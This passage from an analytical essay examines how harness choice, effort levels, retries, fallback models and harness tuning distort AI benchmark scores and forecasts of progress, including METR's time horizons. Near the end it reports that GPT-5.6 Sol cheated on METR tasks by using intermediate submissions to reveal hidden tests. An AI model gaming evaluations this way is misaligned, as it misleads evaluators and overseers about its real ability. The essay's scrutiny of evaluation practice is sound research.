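| Memory | Footnote: two settings, unnamed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of tries | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
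| Budget | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Footnote: 300-turn limit |
| Task subset | Not stated | Beside the score | Beside the score | Footnote |

The OSWorld entry fits three useful details into its row label: the test version, OpenAI's use of the offline tasks, and the use of partial credit in scoring, so a reader who copies the row copies these conditions too.

The ARC-AGI-3 footnote is much less useful. It says that Astra ran in OpenAI's "responses API harness", which changes two settings to match real use more closely. It doesn't name the settings, which are retained reasoning and compaction, or give the score without them. The footnote is attached to Astra's 99.9% but not to the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the next column, so the row looks like an ordinary comparison of two models. Simon Willison, a programmer, gave both of Astra's scores, with the harness and cost for each, in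 one paragraph of a launch-day blog post.

A launch-day comment on the forum Hacker News quotes OpenAI as estimating that Sol would score roughly 30% in the harness that Astra used. If the quotation is accurate, the table could have shown a lead of about 70 points instead of 92. That comparison would have been fairer, although an estimate is weaker evidence than a measured score.

For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions, and it published their text. OpenAI says that the instructions resemble part of the Codex prompt and that it did not optimise them for the test. But FrontierCode's graders assess whether a project could accept the code, so the instructions describe much of what they reward. The footnote does not give Astra's score without the instructions or indicate that rival models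 received similar help. On the Main set, the scores of Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are within 0.2 points of one another, so even a small benefit from the instructions would affect the ranking.

In its ExploitBench footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's 5.5% an artefact of the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for a run at similar settings that hit fewer limits. OpenAI also says that the test contains 20 vulnerabilities. With one attempt at each and no partial credit, every score would be a multiple of 5%, but Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI must therefore have averaged several attempts or given partial credit, but neither is mentioned in the footnote.

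When a company does report the number of tries, readers can learn more from its results. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. In the same post, OpenAI states that Astra solved 88.0% of the SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, Sol would have reached about 96% within four attempts. The much smaller gain means that Sol fails many of these tasks every time, which readers could not have learned from a single score.

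### Choosing the best effort level

Reporting the highest score across effort levels is a mild form of best-of-n. The company runs the test at several levels and publishes the result that the benchmark's own grader scores highest. If the levels differ only by chance, the published figure will be somewhat too high. According to TNW, a draft of the Astra post that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3. That matches Astra's result at max effort in ARC Prize's table, while the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI probably switched from one run to the other before publication.

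Anthropic gave more detail about effort and cost for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) quotes the system card, the technical document published with the model. On FrontierCode 2.0, the model scored 49.1% at extra-high effort for $14.19 per task, but only 45.7% at max effort for $44.70, about three times the cost. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) adds from the same document that high effort cost $6.72 per task. None of the eight agent papers in the audit reported this kind of information.

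The conditions were less equal in Anthropic's comparison with its rivals. Franzen reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% on the same test at medium effort, while Fable scored 49.1% at extra-high effort. Carbon might have done better with more effort, although more effort didn't always improve Fable's scores. The system card notes that the companies used different tasks for another test, CyScenarioBench.

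OpenAI's November announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra expresses cost as a ratio. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. The ratio helps a customer choose between the two models, but it depends on the harness and effort level used for each. For example, Fable 5.2 could look expensive if its harness resent a long history at every step.

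A company also has to choose which of a rival's scores to print. According to the reference site Agentpedia, Anthropic's system card compares several harnesses on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.3% when it worked as a team of agents. OpenAI's September table lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.4%, behind Astra's 91.5%. OpenAI describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards, and Claude would have come first if the table had included the multi-agent score. Neither score for Claude allows a fair comparison with Astra, because the table doesn't identify the harness behind the 87.4% or the 91.5%.

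### Which model answered

Even the model name reported with a result can be incomplete. When Anthropic's safeguards block Claude Fable 5 from answering a prompt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded this switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. Through the API, the same prompt produced a refusal, and the evaluator could either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the task as failed.

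These choices can produce different scores. Suppose the safeguards block 10 of 100 tasks, Fable solves 60 of the other 90, and Opus 4.8 would solve 5 of the blocked 10. The score is 60% if the evaluator counts the blocked tasks as failures, 65% if Opus 4.8 attempts them, and 66.7% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 60% score describes what a customer gets without the fallback, and the 65% score describes what a customer gets with it. The 66.7% score comes closest to measuring Fable alone, but it can mislead because the blocked tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

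Evaluators have used more than one of these methods. OpenAI said in a footnote to its September post that Opus 5 had answered the health questions that Fable 5.1 refused. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI pointed out that the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard leaves nine tasks out of Fable 5.2's score because a fallback model had worked on them. Dropping tasks without such a note would be what Moghadasi and Ghaderi call silent subsetting.

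### Demonstrations outside games

A demonstration is harder to interpret than a benchmark score because it doesn't give a success rate. A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so failures lower the score, but a company that announces a solved problem or a finished software project need not mention the attempts that failed.

In the Astra post, OpenAI announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI reported that Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps. One term in that bound had gone unchanged for more than 80 years. OpenAI published the proofs, material for verifying them and an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

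Anyone with the expertise can check these proofs without knowing anything about the harness, but checking them doesn't show what the harness and the people around it contributed. OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" the bound in the first result, which leaves open who chose the approach and how often someone redirected the work. An abridged record of the reasoning can omit failed attempts and suggestions from staff. OpenAI's earlier account of First Proof was clearer on this point because it described how staff had intervened.

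Commercial demonstrations usually come with less evidence. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model had completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. That passage doesn't give the number of agents, their tools, or how much planning and checking Stripe's engineers did. The two-month figure is an estimate, since no team did the same migration for comparison. If Stripe's automated tests caught the agent's mistakes, the engineers who wrote those tests over many years contributed to the speed.

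Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with several larger achievements from pre-release testing. The models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that a computer can check, and a successful check would be strong evidence that the formal proof is correct, whatever harness produced it. The 30 hours are harder to assess because the amount of work done in that time depends on how many agents were running. A hundred agents would do 3,000 agent-hours of work. The time needed also depends on the starting point, since a model that can build on proofs formalised by other people has much less left to do.

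The starting point also matters in one of the customer accounts that Anthropic selected for the launch. Franzen reports that Joe Haddad, an engineer at the software company Vercel, described projects that Fable 5.2 finished in a few days after his team had spent weeks on them with other models. This suggests that Fable got past obstacles that had stopped the earlier models. But it started with the code and failed attempts from those weeks, so the few days don't measure how long the projects would have taken it from scratch. Franzen recommends that engineering teams measure how often someone has to step in and redirect the agent. Reporting that figure would also make published demonstrations much easier to judge.

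### False statements and omissions

Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked whether each of the twelve papers gave particular details, but did not rerun any experiments. A paper that gave the wrong step limit would therefore have scored as well as one that gave the right limit. Every 0 was for a missing detail, and they found no false statements, though their method could hardly have uncovered one.

Some company documents contain false statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 performed best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to high effort. It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. These look like ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic listed the corrections in a dated changelog at the front of the document, so readers of the first version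 could see what had changed.

OpenAI's edits to the Astra post were harder to follow. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found changes to five metrics. Astra's rate of false claims on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics test FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Sol's ExploitBench score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW says the new figure reflects a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell. Some edits favoured Anthropic, including ones that raised two of its models' scores on a health test.

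OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that all of these, and the grading, are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. This plausibly explains the edits, and it means the harness behind a published number may be only hours old. Readers still can't tell which version of a figure was right. Both could be accurate if the runs used different harnesses, but readers would need a description of each run to know.

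Missing details can make errors impossible to detect. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of items in its hallucination test. With 100 items, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers and could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would be 220 answers, and something about the model, the harness or the grading must have changed.

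## Should models share one harness or each use its best?

With full disclosure, a reader would know that two models ran in different harnesses, but not which harnesses they should have run in, and evaluators disagree about that. Some run every model in one shared harness, some run each model in the harness its developer built for it, and some accept either a shared harness or a crossed comparison, in which several models each run in several harnesses.

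### Three positions

ARC Prize defends using one minimal harness for all models because differences in score then come from the models. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a test of fixing software bugs that also uses a single minimal harness, with identical prompts for every model, to provide a reliable baseline. It acknowledges that another harness could raise a particular model's score. Epoch AI also recommends a standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, but it recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best AI can do.

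OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings of its own products because a generic harness can remove something the model depends on, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did with private reasoning. OpenAI says it had already traced a surprisingly low score on at least one earlier public benchmark to the same cause. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one that many evaluators use for all models.

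Zhang and colleagues accept either a shared harness or a crossed comparison, as long as the evaluator discloses the harness. Their smallest crossed design runs two models in each of two harnesses, with the same tasks, budget and stopping rules throughout. They argue that without one of these designs, evaluators can credit a model with gains that came from its harness.

### What a shared harness builds in

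A harness can be identical for every model and still suit some of them better. To make the test more equal, *SWE-rebench* turns off function calling, a feature that lets a model request a tool in a structured format, because only some models support it. But this only affects models trained to call functions, which now have to work in a less familiar way.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

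| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Each column is a proper shared-harness comparison. Inkling comes last in all three, which is good evidence that it is the weakest of these models on these tasks. But it trails GLM-5.3 by 4.8 points in OpenCode and 12.5 in Pi, and an evaluator who used only one harness could not have known how much the gap depended on that choice. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.3 in two harnesses and trails it by about four tasks in Pi, a deficit that could easily be chance.

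A shared harness can also favour the model its developers had in mind. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to rewrite another agent's harness to raise that agent's score, then tested the finished harnesses with different models. On three of the four benchmarks, every rewritten harness lost part of its gain with the new models. On the fourth, the original harness did not work at all, so any working replacement was an improvement. A minimal harness reduces this risk because it contains less to tune, but leaving something out is also a design choice, as the deleted reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

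### What a best harness rewards

If each company uses its own harness, the score also reflects how much work went into that harness. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, originally had a common harness called SEAL. Zhang and colleagues report that the six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and it reached 55.4% in Claude Code. Comparing that figure with the other models' SEAL scores would increase its lead from less than five points to at least 9.5.

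Letting each model use its own harness can also narrow the gap between models. Guo and colleagues list results on SWE-bench Verified in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9%, a difference of 9.3 points. With the harnesses their own companies used, the scores were 76.2% and 72.7%, a difference of 3.5 points. This could be because Anthropic built the better harness or because mini-SWE-agent suits Gemini better than Claude, and the scores don't show which.

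The new version of SWE-bench Pro no longer uses a common harness for its main results. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in Claude Code or Codex and the rest in mini-SWE-agent. They attribute each score to a "system", meaning the model, its effort level and its harness. That label is accurate, but the mix of harnesses makes the models themselves harder to compare. Claude Opus 5, run in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the tasks, and Kimi K3, run in mini-SWE-agent, solved 97.5%. The harness may account for some of that small gap. The same problem affects comparisons between Claude models, since Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code and Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent.

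An AI model sometimes performs better in a shared harness than in its developer's own. Ursekar and colleagues had five models rewrite harnesses on four benchmarks. Each model did this work in its developer's coding harness and in two shared ones, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The developer's harness did better than OpenCode in ten of 20 comparisons and worse in the other ten. Against mini-SWE-agent, it did better in six, worse in 13 and the same in one. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that comparisons should use shared harnesses.

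That conclusion is reasonable for work of this kind, but the harness still affected results, even though none was consistently best. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 11% of the possible improvement in Codex and 38% in mini-SWE-agent. On another, it did better in Codex. An evaluator who wants a model's best result therefore has to try several harnesses, which creates a statistical problem.

### Publishing the best of ten

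Suppose a developer tests ten equally good harnesses on 100 tasks each, and each harness would solve 60% of tasks in the long run. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Some scores will be above 60% by luck, and the developer publishes only the highest.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, which is 7.5 points when the standard error is 4.9 points. The published score is therefore about 67.5% on average, although no harness has a true rate above 60%. A rival with an equally good agent who tried only one harness would appear 7.5 points behind on average.

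The size of the error depends on the number of harnesses and the number of tasks:

| Harnesses tried | Standard errors above the true rate | Average excess with 100 tasks | Average excess with 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 60 | 2.32 | 11.4 points | 5.1 points |

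*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a harness and tests the result. A typical run evaluates about 60 versions.

The errors are usually correlated, because developers test all their harnesses on the same tasks, and an easy set raises every score. In the three-by-three experiment by Dan and colleagues, the task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. If the results of any two harnesses had a correlation of about one third, the excess in the example would fall from 7.5 points to about six. Real harnesses also differ in quality, so the highest scorer will often be one of the better ones, but its score will still be too high on average.

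This seems to happen in practice. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the AI models could check their harnesses on one set of tasks before submitting a final version, which Ursekar and colleagues scored on a hidden set. In 115 of 162 runs, the final score was lower than the model's best score on the first set. If the two sets had been equally hard and there had been no selection effect, about half of the final scores would have been lower. The researchers point out that the hidden tasks may have been harder.

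Held-out tasks, which the developer does not use for choosing, remove this error. In the example, the developer would pick the winner on the first 100 tasks, run it on 100 new ones and publish only the second score. That score would average 60%. Its standard error would still be 4.9 points, but it would be as likely to be too low as too high. The extra cost is modest, since the developer has already run 1,000 attempts and needs only 100 more.

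When there are no held-out tasks, reporting how many harnesses were tried helps readers judge a score. If they know that it is the best of ten on 100 tasks, they can use the table to estimate how much of it may be luck. The estimate is rough, because ten small variations on one design will differ less by chance than ten unrelated designs. Publishing all ten scores would be better. The count also matters when there are held-out tasks, because if a developer runs ten harnesses on them and publishes the best score, that score may again owe something to luck. ARC Prize guards against this by telling companies that its tests are not a development tool and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback.

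### Tuning a harness on the test

The example assumes that the developer designed all ten harnesses in advance. Usually, a developer reads the failures of one version and writes the next to fix them, so later versions can contain solutions to particular tasks. Counting the versions cannot correct for this, but testing on held-out tasks can reveal it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises *Meta-Harness* and similar projects for tuning harnesses with feedback from the benchmarks on which they report results, although *Meta-Harness* did keep separate test sets for its text-classification experiments. Wang and colleagues let three models revise a harness using 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used ten more to choose a version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% with both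 the original and revised harnesses.

They interpret this as severe overfitting, but the data don't support that strong a conclusion. When they tuned and tested on the same tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. A test with 34 tasks cannot distinguish a gain of two points from no gain.

The comparison with retries is more informative because it shows that repeated attempts could account for the whole improvement from 67.6% to 79.0%. The higher figure is the average share of tasks solved by at least one of the five successive harnesses that the revision process produced. Five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%, with the benchmark's own tests picking out a correct answer.

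Some tuning carries over to new tasks. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), an automated process developed a harness using GPT-5.4. The harness also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played no part in the tuning, by 8.0 points on the tuning tasks and 3.4 points on held-out tasks. A report that gave only the 8.0-point gain would lead users to expect more than twice the improvement measured on held-out tasks.

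Held-out tasks from the same benchmark fail to expose a shortcut that works on the whole benchmark. In *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), an AI-written harness for the benchmark ALFWorld raised scores almost as much on held-out tasks as on the tuning tasks. But the model that wrote it may already have known the benchmark, and the harness relied on fixed text patterns that small changes could break. *Bad Genius* (2026) proposes that benchmark maintainers keep an archive of altered versions of their tasks and score harnesses on those as well. Harnesses can also be tested on different benchmarks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tests its harness on five that had no role in the first stage of tuning.

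### Chollet's rule

François Chollet of ARC Prize proposed a compromise after the dispute with OpenAI in July. Under his proposal, as The Decoder reports it, a harness is not allowed if someone made it to solve the benchmark or if it contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. General-purpose settings are allowed if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its API users. Chollet acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue", because companies offer different settings. He considers this acceptable if the evaluator clearly reports the settings and the cost.

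Retained reasoning and compaction are clearly allowed, since OpenAI built them for long tasks in general and sells them to any customer. A harness called The Duck is clearly not allowed. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), it turns the state of the game into Python variables and lets a small open model write code to play. It won first place in a competition for building such harnesses, but its score is not comparable to the official results for commercial models.

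Unmodified coding products are harder to classify. In tests by Wang and colleagues on the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3% in plain Claude Code and 43.3% in a stripped-down version of VISTA, a visual harness whose full version has reached perfect scores on those games. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6% in plain Codex and 21.1% in the stripped-down VISTA. Anthropic and OpenAI did not make their products for ARC-AGI-3, and anyone can use them. But both products let the model run code, and Chollet's wording covers API settings, not whole products. ARC Prize's testing policy leaves tools off by default and requires a declaration if they are on, so such a run would be a special case under that policy.

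A general-purpose harness can also be influenced by its developers' experience with a particular benchmark. PRO-LONG, in which ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra separately, gives the model a place to write and run its own code, which would help with many kinds of task. But the PRO-LONG team was an early partner in looking for weaknesses in ARC-AGI-3, and its experience with the games may have influenced the design. Chollet's rule excludes the harness if it did, but an outsider would find it hard to establish whether the design was influenced in this way.

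The model itself may add knowledge of the games to the harness during the test. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 could rewrite its own tools, skills and memory while playing, and its score rose from 43.3% to 77.5%. The harness ended up full of knowledge about the games, which the model had worked out by playing. ARC Prize objected to custom harnesses because people had prepared them for the test, which suggests that a run like this should be allowed if the starting harness is general. Chollet's rule, as reported, does not cover this case.

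The requirement that a setting was "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" also depends on a company's intentions. A company could adjust its compaction until it worked well on the public games, then release it to every customer. The setting would be useful and available to all, and only the company would know why it had made the change. Private games limit the benefit, but they would not remove an advantage that applied to all games of the same type.

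The rule therefore works well for excluding obvious preparation for the test. However, results from different companies' settings still do not compare the models alone, because each score also reflects the company's own memory system.

### The cost of a crossed comparison

A crossed comparison avoids choosing one harness, but it requires a run for every pairing of model and harness. The nine combinations tested by Zhang and colleagues cost $216 and would have taken 84 hours if run one after another. Running the three models only in the fullest harness would have cost $78. These amounts are small because each attempt cost about 12 cents. On ARC-AGI-3, the cheapest GPT-6 Astra run cost over $17,000, so nine runs at that price would cost more than $150,000.

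Someone also has to make every harness work on every task. Before their experiment, Dan and colleagues had to repair task environments in which Pi or OpenCode would not install. Even then, 13 attempts failed because those harnesses and the grader used different versions of a program. Readers might have blamed the models for these failures if nobody had noticed the mismatch.

In return, the evaluator learns whether a ranking depends on the harness, at least among the harnesses tested. Inkling's last place does not depend on the harness, but the order of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 remains uncertain. To save money, the evaluator could test all the models in one harness, then retest only the few whose order matters in a second harness. The second test still needs enough tasks, since 100 were too few to confirm any change in the ranking in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

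### Matching the design to the question

Someone choosing a model to build into their own software should look for a shared-harness comparison, preferably in a harness similar to the one they will use. If their software will keep the model's reasoning between steps, a test that deletes it could lead them to choose the wrong model. When two models have similar scores, a crossed comparison is worth the money, because a lead that disappears in a second harness may also disappear in theirs.

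Someone choosing a product should compare products as their companies sell them, using the same tasks and time limits and listing each product's price. This customer doesn't need to know how much of the result is due to the model or the harness. Chollet's rule fits this purpose well, since it allows what customers can buy and excludes what a company built only for the test. The results should name the whole system, as they do in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, because they may not hold for the same model in another product.

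To measure what a model is capable of, developers should use the best harness they can find, even one made for the task. The result depends partly on their engineering effort, so they should report how many harnesses they tried and what the search cost, and take the final score from held-out tasks. A high score then shows that the model can do the work with that much help. A low score doesn't rule this out, because there may be a better harness that the developers didn't find within their budget.

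## How do harness differences distort forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters fit a trend to the scores of models released months or years apart and extend it to a future date, but the harness often changes along with the model. If the later scores come from better harnesses, part of the slope is due to the harness, and the forecaster implicitly assumes that harnesses will keep improving at the same rate. The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 exaggerated the progress made over two months, because only Astra had the adapter.

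An outdated harness can cause the opposite error by hiding what developers have improved. Epoch AI may have seen this when it checked whether AI progress had sped up. Three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, showed acceleration. WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, did not. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on working without tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

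### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human professionals take, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the curve can take the form

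P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

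METR chooses the harness separately for each model. It first tries the model on a small development set, picks a harness such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether the token budget was large enough. The harness can therefore vary across the models in METR's trend, though METR doesn't search widely for the best one.

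Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt revised his expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly because horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with roughly 210 days historically. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, puts growth at about tenfold a year and says this rate suggests AGI within about three years.

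Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast of AI time horizons for the end of 2026. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised this to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

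### How a new harness changes a trend

If horizons double every D months, a harness that multiplies the horizon by m looks like D × log₂ m months of progress. With a doubling time of four months and a harness that multiplies the horizon by 1.5, this is 4 × log₂ 1.5, or about 2.3 months. The same harness gain is worth more months when the underlying trend is slower:

| Harness multiplies the horizon by | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
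|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 months | 1.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 months | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |

All three doubling times are close to estimates METR has published. Its original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which gave doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the original plot, which is close to the 131-day estimate.

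The error grows when a forecaster extends the trend. Suppose an agent's horizon would rise from one hour to eight in a year with the same harness, doubling every four months. If the evaluator switches to the better harness just before the second measurement, the result is 12 hours instead of eight. The doubling time then appears to be 12 / log₂ 12, or 3.3 months, and the forecast for the following year is 144 hours. If the harness gain happened only once, the correct figure is 8 × 8 × 1.5, or 96 hours. The forecast is 50% too high after one year and would be 125% too high after two.

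A harness that holds back every model by the same factor distorts forecasts less. It lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the forecaster gets the growth rate right but expects each milestone too late. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a similar pattern for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. Systematic errors in these estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This finding doesn't apply to a harness that suits new models better than old ones, because that changes the slope.

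METR faced this problem when it moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move changed some prompts and other parts of the harness. METR ran five models in both systems on the original tasks to measure the effect.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
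| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o's horizon was about 1.5 times as long in Vivaria as in Inspect, the same factor as in the worked example. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR attributes to some sensitivity to the harness. But the effect nearly disappeared on the new tasks, where o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The changes also went in both directions, so METR could not have corrected the old results by multiplying them by one number.

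In this update, the choice of tasks affected the estimates more than the harness did. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. These changes made the trend steeper, much as a harness that helped newer models more would have.

### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

Critics say METR's default harnesses are too basic to capture recent progress. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real-world improvement in 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses it.

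In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with earlier measurements in its default harnesses. For Opus 4.5, the default was ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it was Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions and more copies rate them. The agent then takes the highest-rated action.

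To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled its data (bootstrapping) and counted how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the data favor Triframe, but not strongly enough to establish a difference.

The post doesn't state how many tasks or runs the comparison included. It used the new suite of 228 tasks, and at METR's usual six runs per task, each agent would have had more than a thousand runs. Even with that many runs, the horizon estimates are uncertain. In the January update, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729), and GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (95% interval 117 to 480).

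These intervals give a rough idea of how large a difference between harnesses the comparison could have missed. If the errors for Opus 4.5 in the two harnesses were independent and as large as in January, the ratio of its two horizons could be off by a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both harnesses faced the same tasks and some of the error cancels out. But METR didn't publish an interval for the ratio, and the comparison could easily have missed a 1.5-fold advantage for Claude Code, which equals 2.3 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The result does make an advantage as large as fourfold unlikely.

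METR also checked whether the products had enough tokens. The original budget was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every harness. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR reran it with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon hardly changed. But METR describes its adaptations of both products as rough, and it tested Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the harness better. According to the post, this would probably not more than double the horizon, though a doubling would amount to four months of progress.

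Developers built both products mainly for work with a person who checks in regularly, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though no user was present to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway. A programmer watching the screen could have corrected either problem. So Claude Code may have greatly increased what programmers got done in 2025 without lengthening the horizon on METR's tasks. The critics could therefore be right about programmers' experience even if they are wrong about the chart.

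Earlier METR tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvement from these products. This makes it less likely that the February result was a fluke.

METR's later work makes it hard to extend the finding to current models. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model in ReAct. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The harness can influence how often a model cheats, so changing the harness could now greatly change the measured horizon even if the model's programming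 skill stays the same.

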